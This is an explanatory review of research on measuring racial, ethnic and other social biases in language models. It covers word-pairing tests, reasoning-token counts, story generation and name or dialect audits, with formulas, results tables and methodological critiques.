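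The researchers took the labels and words from 21 human IATs and replaced pictures of faces with words. Nine of the tests concern race, ethnicity or language, four concern gender, three religion, and five health, a category that includes age and weight. The researchers ran each test 50 times on each of eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

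For a test that pairs racial labels with good and bad words, the score is

score = share of bad words given the Black label + share of good words given the white label − 1

Suppose a model pairs 7 of 8 negative words with Black-associated names and 6 of 8 positive words with white-associated names. Its score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and −1 means that every pairing goes against it. A model that chose at random would average zero, and one that paired all 16 words with the same group's names would also score zero, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

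The article's equation gives a slightly different result for this example, 0.635, because it divides by the number of words assigned to each label (nine and seven) instead of the number of bad and good words. The article's worked example uses the simpler version.

### Choosing between two people

Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each pairing test. The model makes up short profiles of two people, one from each group, and then assigns them two roles. In one task, a Black and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". In another, the police suspect two members of the same Mafia, and the model chooses which one to suspect more of crimes such as armed robbery and which of crimes such as money laundering. In the hiring tasks, the model decides which candidate should apply for a high-status job and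 which for a low-status one.

The decision score is the share of answers that give the less desirable role to the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias. These are the averages across models for the nine tests of race, ethnicity and language, from the tables that Bai and colleagues provide in the article's supplement:

| Labels and words in the pairing test | Association score (−1 to 1) | Decision score (0 to 1) |
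|---|---|---|
| "Dark" and "light", good and bad words | 0.781 | 0.539 |
| "Black" and "white", good and bad words | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| "Black" and "white", guilt and innocence | 0.487 | 0.639 |
| "Black" and "white", weapons and harmless objects | 0.487 | 0.531 |
| English learners and other students, good and bad words | 0.080 | 0.549 |
| Hispanic and white names, good and bad words | −0.023 | 0.738 |
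| Black and white names, good and bad words | −0.027 | 0.722 |
| Asian and white names, good and bad words | −0.030 | 0.783 |
| Arab and white names, good and bad words | −0.105 | 0.745 |

The association scores were high when the labels were "black" and "white" and close to zero when the labels were names. When "black" and "white" were paired with good and bad words, GPT-4 and both Claude models scored 0.998, almost the maximum, while the smallest Llama model scored 0.070. Larger models generally scored higher. A conventional benchmark had found almost no bias in GPT-4. When questions left out the information needed to answer them, GPT-4 correctly indicated this 98% of the time instead of giving a stereotyped answer.

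The table for the large-scale round shows consistent bias on only 15 of the 21 stereotypes, although the main article reports bias on 19. The article counts a weaker bias against Black and Arab names among the 19, but the average for Black names in the table doesn't differ significantly from zero. Results for names also varied between rounds. In a smaller pilot, GPT-4 scored 0.321 for Black names and 0.892 for Hispanic names, but in the later round it scored about zero for both. Its score for pairing "black" and "white" with good and bad words barely changed (0.997 and 0.998).

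The result for Black names may be due more to the choice of names than to the models. The test used surnames, such as Johnson for Black people and Miller for white people. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so a model may not associate "Johnson" with a particular race.

#### Do pairings predict decisions?

In the table, the tests with the highest association scores are not those with the highest decision scores. The four name comparisons show no stereotyped association but the most biased decisions. Part of the reason may be that the hiring tasks in the large-scale round signalled race by describing a candidate's accent instead of giving a name. Hiring may also bring out stereotypes that a drawing competition doesn't. Whatever the reason, a model's association score on one test is a poor guide to how it will decide in a different situation.

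Bai and colleagues found a clearer link when they gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds that GPT-4 decided against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high (b = 0.986 in a logistic regression). If GPT-4 decided against that group half of the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73% of the time at a score of 1.

This evidence is limited because GPT-4's word pairings were still in the prompt when it made the decision, so it may have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. The decision also used the same concepts as the pairing task, such as "painful" and "joyful", which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make it less like a real decision. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapted both tasks to medicine and tested ten models. It also found that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory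 decisions, which suggests that the link isn't limited to GPT-4.

GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no than when it compared two people. It still answered yes less often when the decision was whether to give an unfavourable role to someone from the non-marginalised group, with a yes-to-no ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.85 to 0.97 for the other combinations of group and role.

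### Whether reasoning lowers the scores

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, examines how this affects the pairing test. It covers the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, so it leaves out the comparisons of names by ethnicity. These are the average scores across all 15:

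| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly lowered the scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made no significant difference for the other two. The Claude result is more convincing than the OpenAI one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so other differences may have contributed to the gap between them. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. The medical study also found that step-by-step thinking did not significantly reduce bias.

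The effect also varied by stereotype. Scores fell most for the test that pairs "black" and "white" with guilt and innocence, followed by the test that pairs men's and women's names with career and family. They hardly changed for skin tone or weight. A plausible explanation is that words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" often describe things other than people, so a model is less likely to detect a stereotype in those tests than when "black" appears next to "criminal".

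A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. Words such as "restore" and "provide" tend to appear near pleasant words, and words such as "cause" and "peddle" near unpleasant ones, although people rate them all as roughly neutral. Models showed the expected associations for these words too, but reasoning didn't reduce them. Reasoning therefore seems to lower scores by letting some models apply what they learned in post-training about social groups. The underlying association may remain, and a model could still act on it in a task that looks less like a test of bias.

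### Counting reasoning instead of time

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the reasoning tokens a model wrote before answering and used the count as a substitute for response time. They assumed that a harder pairing would require more tokens.

In the pairing test by Bai and colleagues, the model chooses which words go together. Lee and Lai instead told the model which pairing to use, as the human IAT does. In one condition, they instructed it to categorise white-associated names as pleasant and Black-associated names as unpleasant. In the other, they reversed the pairing. The model then had to place one name in the correct category. Nearly any model can do this, so they compared how much reasoning it wrote in each condition.

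They used the same ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used for word vectors. Three concerned race, all with names and pleasant or unpleasant words, and three concerned gender. The table shows whether each model wrote more or fewer reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association:

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
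| Race, names from the first IAT study | more | more | more | more | fewer |
| Race, names from a hiring experiment | more | more | more | more | fewer |
| Race, names from a later IAT study | more | no clear difference | no clear difference | more | fewer |
| Gender (career, mathematics and science) | more | more | more | more | fewer |
| Flowers and insects; instruments and weapons; young and old people | more | more | more | more | more |
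| Mental and physical illness | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | more | fewer |

For o3-mini, the differences on the race tests were moderately large, at 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. Across all ten tests, it wrote an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the association.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the usual pattern for flowers and insects but reversed it on all the tests of race and gender. On the race tests, it wrote about 47 to 58 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause, and its refusals fit this explanation. It refused 21% of all tasks, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype, whereas 85% of o3-mini's came when the rule went against it. The main analysis left out refusals, which tended to be long, but safety training may also have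 lengthened Claude's responses when it followed stereotyped instructions.

Claude often recognised the test. The term "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, seven times in DeepSeek-R1's and never in that of the two open models. But recognition doesn't explain the reversal in any simple way, because the term appeared more often when the rule went against the stereotype, which is when Claude wrote less.

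A token count can therefore reflect either a pairing that is hard to make or one that the model tends to avoid. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation for long reasoning in *The First Impression Problem*. They found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. A stereotype could produce such a guess, which would fit the results for the other four models. But other first guesses could have the same effect, so extra tokens alone don't show that a stereotype caused them. Lee and Lai also didn't press the models to answer quickly, whereas people taking the IAT must answer as fast as they can.

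### One measure for people and models

None of these scores can be compared directly with a human IAT score, and Bai and colleagues caution against doing so. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided the problem by giving people and models the same task and analysing the answers the same way.

In the free association task, a person sees a cue word and gives the first three words that come to mind. An existing dataset contains answers from 100 people for each of about 12,000 cues. A matching dataset contains 100 sets of answers per cue from each of the models Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. Abramski and colleagues turned each dataset into a network by linking cues to answers, with stronger links for answers given more often.

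They then simulated what happens when someone thinks of a word. The program gives one word, such as "african", some activation. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, sending more along stronger links. After many steps, the activation that has reached another word shows how closely the network connects the two, even if nobody gave one as an answer to the other. Finally, the researchers used people's ratings to test whether the words that received the most activation tended to be pleasant or unpleasant.

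For ethnicity, they compared "european", "african", "hispanic", "asian" and "indigenous". In the human network, "african" had much more negative associations than the other words, and "european" had the most positive. "African" also had more negative associations in all three models, but "european" was not the most positive in any of them. Overall, the differences between ethnic groups were at least as large in people as in the models. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that models generally exaggerate people's racial associations, although it covers only three models.

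The comparison is fairer than one between sorting times and word counts, but the results don't transfer easily to African Americans. "African" may bring to mind a continent, with its wildlife, poverty or wars, more than Black people in the United States. Abramski and colleagues avoided "black" and "white" because each word appears only once in the network, so associations with race would be mixed with associations with colour. The human answers also came from 100 different people per cue, whereas each model answered the same cue 100 times. Haiku's network averaged only eight links per word, compared with 26 in the human network, because its answers varied less or because of other differences.

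### Does a forced choice reveal an association or create one?

A model that must write one of two labels after every word will produce some pattern. The format may encourage a perfect split between good and bad words, which looks like strong prejudice, because the model writes one pair at a time and each pair becomes part of the context for the next. Once it has put "awful" beside one name, it may then put "terrible" beside the same name to continue the pattern.

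The results for Black and white surnames suggest that this happens. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4's average score was close to zero (−0.046), but the 95% confidence interval, based on 50 runs, extended from −0.313 to 0.220. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.94, close to the largest possible on a scale from −1 to 1. In most runs, then, GPT-4 must have given nearly all the good words to one surname and nearly all the bad words to the other. The race it favoured changed from run to run, so the scores cancelled out. One sample answer in the supplement shows such a split against the stereotype, with all four pleasant words beside "kim" and all four unpleasant ones beside "fraser".

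A single answer, even an extreme one, is therefore poor evidence of an association, and the direction of the answers over many runs is much better. If a model always splits the words perfectly and gives the bad ones to the Black label in 70% of runs, every answer scores 1 or −1, but the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4's average of 0.998 means that it gave the bad words to "black" in every run, although the order of the words changed. The forced choice can't have created that consistency, but it may have exaggerated the strength of the association, because a slight preference would also produce a score near 1 if it always led the model to make the same first choice.

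A model may consistently pair "black" with bad words for reasons other than race, since "black" has unfavourable meanings as a colour, as in "black mood". Even the weapons test has this problem, since revolvers are often black and ice cream is often white. In one sample answer, the model wrote "black" after "wallet" as well as after every weapon.

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the colour meanings of "black" and "white" matter. When they added words to the prompt making clear that it was about colours, the post-trained Llama 3 model paired "black" with the negative item in 93.6% of its answers, almost the same share as without those words. Then, while a smaller Llama 3 model did the task, they replaced its internal activity for "black" and "white" with the activity those words produce after the word "Race". The share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%,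 and for weapons alone from 90.0% to 57.5%.

The drop may have occurred partly because the model stopped drawing on the meanings of black as a colour. Sun and colleagues favour another explanation, that recognising race triggers the caution the model learned in post-training. Their result with names such as DeShawn and Jake supports this, because the model favoured Black names in that test, and removing the colour meaning alone wouldn't cause that. Under either explanation, a score for "black" and "white" doesn't measure only racial association.

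The token counts are better evidence on this point. Lee and Lai used first names instead of colour words and assigned both pairings, so the models' choices could not have created a pattern. Four of the five models still used more reasoning tokens to pair Black names with pleasant words on at least two of the three race tests. An association with the names explains this difference better than the format of the task does.

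### What "implicit" means for a model

Psychologists often call a bias implicit if it operates automatically, or if a person is unaware of it or can't easily control it. Researchers who study models use the term in different ways. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to describe an indirect way of measuring associations, without implying anything about whether a model is conscious of them. Lee and Lai mean that some pairings take less processing than others. The paper on inference-time reasoning treats implicit bias as the product of learning which words and ideas occur together.

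The word "implicit" is easiest to defend when it means "indirect", but in that sense it describes the question more than the model. A person taking the IAT reveals an association through small differences in speed, which are hard to control. A model that writes "horrible – black" has stated the pairing openly and could have written something else. Claude's references to the IAT also show that a model can recognise the purpose of the task.

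Treating a model's answers without reasoning as its implicit associations and its answers with reasoning as its explicit ones doesn't work well either. Reasoning changed answers about some social stereotypes in some companies' models, but it left the associations of words such as "restore" and "cause" in place. The models rated these words as about equally pleasant when asked directly, so reasoning should have weakened their associations too if it brought out explicit views.

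## What models write about people of different racial groups

A word-pairing test gives a model two labels to choose from, and this format can exaggerate an association or create one. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a model for a story, a character description or a list of traits, which is also closer to how people use chat assistants. They then have to turn hundreds of texts into a score, and each scoring method can distort the result.

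### From many texts to one score

Researchers start with a prompt that names a group, such as "Write a story about a Hispanic man", and change only the group from one version to the next. They run each version many times because a single story about a Black athlete shows very little. If a model makes 40 of 100 Black characters athletes but only 5 of 100 white ones, it associates Black people with sport. The prompts may also differ in how unusual their wording is. Writers often don't mention that a character is white, so "a white American man" is a more unusual phrase than "a man" and may lead a model to unusual material.

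The simplest analysis is to count words. If "resilient" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words in stories about Black women and 5 of every 10,000 in stories about white men, the ratio is 6, and "resilient" counts as a distinctive word for Black women. Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky compared groups by their distinctive words in *Marked Personas* (2023). Counting can uncover stereotypes that nobody thought to test for. But the ratios depend on the reference group, a few uses of a rare word can produce a very high ratio, and a simple count doesn't distinguish "lazy" from "never lazy".

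Other researchers use dictionaries, meaning lists that sort words by topic and often score them. "Friendly" might count as high warmth and "insincere" as low warmth. Researchers can compare a model's texts with people's free lists because the same categories apply to both. Dictionaries miss any word they don't include, and they usually ignore context. Sentiment analysis is a broader version that scores only how favourable the language is.

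Researchers can also measure how alike the texts about a group are. A program called an encoder converts each text into a vector, and cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. This method requires no list of traits, but researchers can't tell from a high score what the texts have in common. Using a different encoder may also change the result.

### An early comparison with human ratings

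Before chat assistants became common, researchers often tested models that fill in blanks. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) compared the stereotypes in two of these, BERT and RoBERTa, with people's ratings of 25 American social groups. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how American society views each group on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful, taken from the agency-beliefs-communion model of stereotypes. The researchers recruited 247 people but discarded the answers of 114 who failed attention or consistency checks.

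To test the models, the researchers used sentences such as "That [group] is [trait]". One score measures how much naming the group raises the probability of the trait. Cao and colleagues also introduced a sensitivity test, which calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change for the trait to become the most probable word. They reasoned that a model may have read few sentences about some groups, so a small change could overturn its predictions about them.

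RoBERTa with the sensitivity test came closest to the human ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.199. Tau is 1 if every pair of items is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if half of the pairs are, so 0.199 means that about 60% of pairs matched. Cao and colleagues call the agreement moderate, but on the scale they cite it falls on the border between weak and moderate.

In tests of combined groups such as "Asian teenager", RoBERTa's associations usually reflected age or political party more than race. A story about a Black teenager and one about a Black senator might therefore show quite different stereotypes, and a researcher who prompts only for "a Black person" would miss the difference.

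### What a stereotype is about, and which way it points

Nicolas and Caliskan had to sort the answers by content before they could compare their models' trait lists with people's. They first used a program to group similar answers, which produced 59 clusters. Some were useful, such as one about wealth, but two contained words that merely shared a spelling pattern, such as starting with "un", and nine mixed several topics. The researchers therefore used dictionaries that psychologists had developed for traits people list in their own words.

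The dictionaries, which cover 14 kinds of content, accounted for 93.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. Warmth and competence accounted for only about 54% of ChatGPT's and Mixtral's answers, and 63% of Llama 3's. Some of the remaining answers described groups as foreign.

High coverage means that the dictionaries contain most of the models' words, but the categories can still mislead. For example, the dictionaries count "aggressive" as high assertiveness, which is part of competence, although the word is rarely a compliment.

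*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), a companion study by the same researchers, separates two properties that many tests combine. Direction is where a group's traits fall on a dimension, such as the range from incompetent to competent. Representativeness, or prominence, is how much of the stereotype concerns that dimension.

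Suppose a model lists ten traits for each of two groups, and each competence trait scores 1 if it is high and −1 if it is low:

| | High-competence traits | Low-competence traits | Other traits | Direction | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 2 | 2 | (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Second group | 3 | 1 | 6 | (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

A test of direction would find no difference between the groups, although the model writes about competence twice as much for the first group. People's stereotypes can differ in the same way. In earlier surveys, Americans rated Black and Asian people as similarly neutral on both warmth and competence, but when they listed traits freely, warmth was more prominent for Black people and competence for Asian people.

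The companion study tested ChatGPT and SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. For the names of social groups, direction accounted for only 3 to 6% of the variation in prominence. In both models, Hispanic and white surnames did not differ significantly in the direction of competence, but they differed in its prominence by about one standard deviation or more. An audit that checked only whether the model called Hispanic people incompetent would have found little wrong. Direction and prominence were more closely related for surnames in ChatGPT, where direction accounted for 27% of the variation in prominence for competence and 37% for warmth.

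ChatGPT rated groups more favourably overall when their stereotypes included more competent traits, but the difference was significant only when competence was a prominent part of the stereotype.

ChatGPT was asked for characteristics that the culture associates with each group, so its answers show which stereotypes it has learned. It might not use the same traits in a story.

### Favourable stereotypes

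Sentiment scores often suggest that models treat Black people well. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) scored texts that four models wrote when the prompt named a group. A higher score means more favourable language:

| | Median for Black people | Lowest median for any group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.10 (Asian people) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.10 (white people) |
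| Command R+ | 0.18 | 0.10 (Asian people) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.08 (white people) |

Texts about Black people had the highest median in every model except Command R+, where texts about Hispanic people scored 0.19.

Favourable descriptions can still be stereotypes. Lin and Li describe an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote stories about people from different groups. Stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu, and descriptions of Latina women often used "passionate", "vibrant" and "curvaceous". A sentiment program may score these adjectives as positive, so repeating them can raise the group's score. Because the score measures only how pleasant the words are, it would not show whether other women were described by their work or ideas instead.

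The trait lists from Nicolas and Caliskan contain an example of this problem. Across all 87 categories, words about health were mostly at the unhealthy end for both ChatGPT and people, with average directions of −0.40 and −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average favourability of the health content was 0.18 for ChatGPT and −0.31 for people. ChatGPT's lists still associated social groups with poor health, but in more favourable language. Someone who looked only at favourability might conclude that ChatGPT's lists did not contain the stereotype.

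Favourable stereotypes can do harm. An employer who thinks of Black applicants as musical and passionate may not consider them for an accounting job, and teachers who expect a student to be good at mathematics because she is Asian may give her less help when she struggles. These stereotypes can also make a trait seem natural to everyone in a group.

Post-training may encourage this kind of writing, since it discourages insults more directly than clichés. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, collected more than 10,000 completions from one model and found its answers about minority groups overly cautious. The answers emphasized diversity and equity so strongly that they contained little else about the group. Such answers would probably get high sentiment scores.

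### Do models make some groups sound more alike?

People tend to see groups with less status and power as more uniform, and members of those groups often see their own group this way too. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether GPT-3.5 writes about such groups more uniformly. They asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women, in 13 formats from biographies to horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in total.

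They used BERT as the encoder and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt. With 500 texts, that makes 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs per prompt. They then standardised the results, so that 0 is the average similarity and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Asian Americans | 0.10 | 0.11 |
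| Hispanic Americans | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| White Americans | −0.21 | −0.21 |

With men and women combined, texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than those about white Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are modest. A random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

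The analysis covers about 13 million pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

The two most similar stories about African American men both open with "In a world divided by prejudice" and praise a man who overcomes stereotypes through compassion. A sentiment test would rate them as positive, but the similarity score can pick up their shared theme. If GPT-3.5 often makes racism the subject of stories about Black men but varies the subject of stories about white men, the stories about Black men will be more alike.

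#### Is the encoder responsible?

Encoders learn from human writing, so they may also contain stereotypes. BERT could give two texts about African Americans similar vectors partly because it represents African Americans as a uniform group. Lee and colleagues found the same racial gaps with six other combinations of encoder and layer, but all the encoders could have the same bias.

*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoids encoders. It examines single words or short expressions that GPT-4 supplied for different groups on 18 topics, and measures the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

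P = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that give word i. If a model answers "park" 80% of the time and "café" 20% of the time, P is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. If its answers are split 50%, 30% and 20% among three words, P is 0.62, which means the answers vary more.

GPT-4 showed no consistent racial gap across the topics. This seriously challenges the earlier result because it suggests that the encoder may have produced some or all of the earlier gap. The question is still open, though, because the longer texts may have been alike in plot or theme, which one-word answers don't have.

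*Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025) tests whether the gap comes from how models choose each word. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 chose words more predictably when they wrote about Black Americans. The pattern appeared in only some of the models tested, so it can't be the general explanation.

Any similarity score also needs a suitable baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that different models give nearly the same answers to open questions. It finds that much of a similarity of about 0.7 came from the answers' shared language, topic, length and style, which answers can share even when they express different ideas. Lee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing groups within the same formats and at about the same length, but they couldn't hold the topic constant because the model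 chose it.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports a similar racial gap for pictures of Black people from three image generators, but it too compares vectors. The size of the gap will remain uncertain until someone finds the gap in longer texts without using an encoder, perhaps by having people judge the stories.

### Stories in ten languages

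Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for stereotypes without choosing them in advance. Their prompt gives a story's main character one characteristic, such as a religion, a region of origin or a type of job, and places the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview or a family dinner. The model makes up the rest. With 79 characteristics, this gives 2,844 stories from each model in each language, or about 650,000 across 23 models and ten languages.

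Three language models, two of which had also written stories for the study, then read each story and recorded the character's age, education, job and other details. When the models disagreed, the researchers generally recorded the detail as unknown. The researchers checked 30 stories by hand, all in English or French, and found that the recorded details contradicted their own reading 4.8% of the time. The error rate in the other eight languages is unknown.

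To find associations, they calculated the lift:

lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

Lift is how common a detail is among characters with a given characteristic, divided by how common it is among all characters in the comparison. If 12% of characters from one region are farmers, compared with 5% overall, the lift is 2.4. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A high lift doesn't mean most characters fit the pattern, since 88% of the characters from that region aren't farmers.

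#### How people judged the associations

The method produced 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as children being students. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK to rate how far they agreed that an association reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked separately whether the pattern was common in reality, because a stereotype can match a real difference and still do harm. About eight people rated each association, and the researchers called it harmful if its median rating for harm was at least 4.

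By this standard, 15% of the associations were harmful. Every model produced some, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a well-known test of bias in answering questions, so a high score on that test doesn't mean a model will avoid repeating stereotypes across thousands of stories.

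The ratings are a rough guide. Nearly 90% of the raters were white, and all lived in one country. Each association also received only about eight ratings, so the averages are unstable. On average, raters scored the association between living in a city and having no children higher (4.29) than the association between being Jewish and working in finance (3.86), which has a long history in antisemitic writing.

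#### What the stories linked with ethnicity

StereoTales records region of origin and religion instead of American racial groups. These are some of the associations it found:

| Characteristic in the prompt | Detail the model added | Models, out of 23 | Average harm rating | Common in reality, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Oceania | Basic education | 4 | 4.57 | No |
| From South-East Asia | Basic education | 1 | 4.14 | Yes |
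| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | 3.86 | No |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Job in agriculture | 2 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 3.71 | No |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 3.71 | Yes |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Job in science or technology | 6 | 1.57 | Don't know |

The association between Jewish people and finance is the most widespread of these. Twelve models tended to make financiers Jewish, and nine tended to make Jewish characters financiers. For sub-Saharan Africa, more models added a job in science or technology than one in agriculture, so the stories don't all follow the most familiar stereotype.

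The study can't show whether the models stereotype African Americans, because a Black character from Chicago and a white one from Toronto would both count as North American. To test for racial stereotypes, researchers would have to add race to the prompts and to the details recorded from each story.

The prompt may also increase the number of associations, because it tells the model to reveal many details about the character's background and suggests some, including ethnicity, education and housing. An ordinary user who asks for a bedtime story gives no such instruction, and the model might leave those details out.

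Changing the language of the prompt changed the stereotypes. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated. Le Jeune and colleagues think models pick up the stereotypes common in each language's training text. This fits the results, but they did not trace any association to its source. Instructions that forbade stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but instructions that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not.

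### Consistent choices are not always stereotyped

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Zihao Sun, November 2026) also compares languages, but with text written by people. The audit uses 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype. The models then chose which group belonged in the post. For race, they chose between Black and white people. The six models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are older than most of those in StereoTales.

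Each model answered ten times for each post. If it chose the stereotyped option X times, the score is

B = 2 |X − 5| / 10

A model scores 1 whether it chooses the stereotyped option all ten times or rejects it all ten times, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. Sun therefore warns that a high score shows only that a model's choices are concentrated on one option, not that it endorses the stereotype.

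Chance also produces scores above zero, because ten coin tosses usually don't split evenly. A model that chose at random would score 0.246 on average. The average score for race was 0.245 in English, almost exactly the chance level, compared with 0.285 in French, 0.305 in Spanish and 0.323 in German. Without the direction of the choices, the three higher scores don't show whether the models favoured the stereotype or avoided it. The posts also differed between languages, so the ranking may reflect what people discuss on Reddit as much as how the models behave.

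The audit separates favourable from unfavourable stereotypes only for gender in English. All six models made more concentrated choices for the unfavourable stereotypes, with an average score of 0.293 compared with 0.200 for the favourable ones. The lower average is below the level expected by chance. Because the test balanced the order of the options, a model could score this low by often picking the first one, so a low score may not be a sign of fairness.

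## Names and dialect in ratings, text labelling and hiring

In a paired audit, researchers prepare two copies of the same text, change one racial cue, such as a name, and ask the model to judge each copy. If the judgements differ consistently, the cue must be responsible. Stories written by a model are harder to compare because the model makes up most of the details, so two stories about different groups can differ in many ways besides race.

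### From employers to language models

Economists developed the method of testing employers with invented résumés. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent such résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave a similar test to 14 language models, asking each to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no.

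GPT-3.5 judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. It answered yes only to the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs, and only to the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The gap can be smaller than the share of pairs in which the name changed the decision (1,396 pairs here), because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

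Comparing two names doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name as a control. Some models scored the named résumés lower than the control and others scored them higher. One version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified applicant above the control only when the name was distinctively Black.

### What a name or a dialect carries besides race

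A paired audit can show that a cue changed a judgement, but not which part of the cue changed it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that carry out decisions, treats its name lists as a deliberately coarse proxy for race, because some names signal race more strongly than others and the signal overlaps with social class.

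Switching from SAE to AAE changes a text more than swapping a name does, because it can change the grammar of every sentence and may also change the register, which is how formal the text seems. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three open models write messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained probes, simple programs that predict those traits from a model's internal activity. Casual words such as "yeah" and "gonna" were more common in the messages from "incompetent" users. In tests on matched texts, the probes rated AAE as much less competent than white mainstream English and slightly less warm. This fits a stereotype of Black Americans, but a reaction to informal writing could produce much of the same pattern.

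Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues to a user's race lead to the same conclusion about bias. In 14.8 million prompts, they asked three models for advice about health, salaries and the law, signalling race by first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. The right answer never depended on race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other white users. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time.

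They also had the models guess each user's race. The table shows how often each model identified a user as Black when the cue was meant to signal that:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

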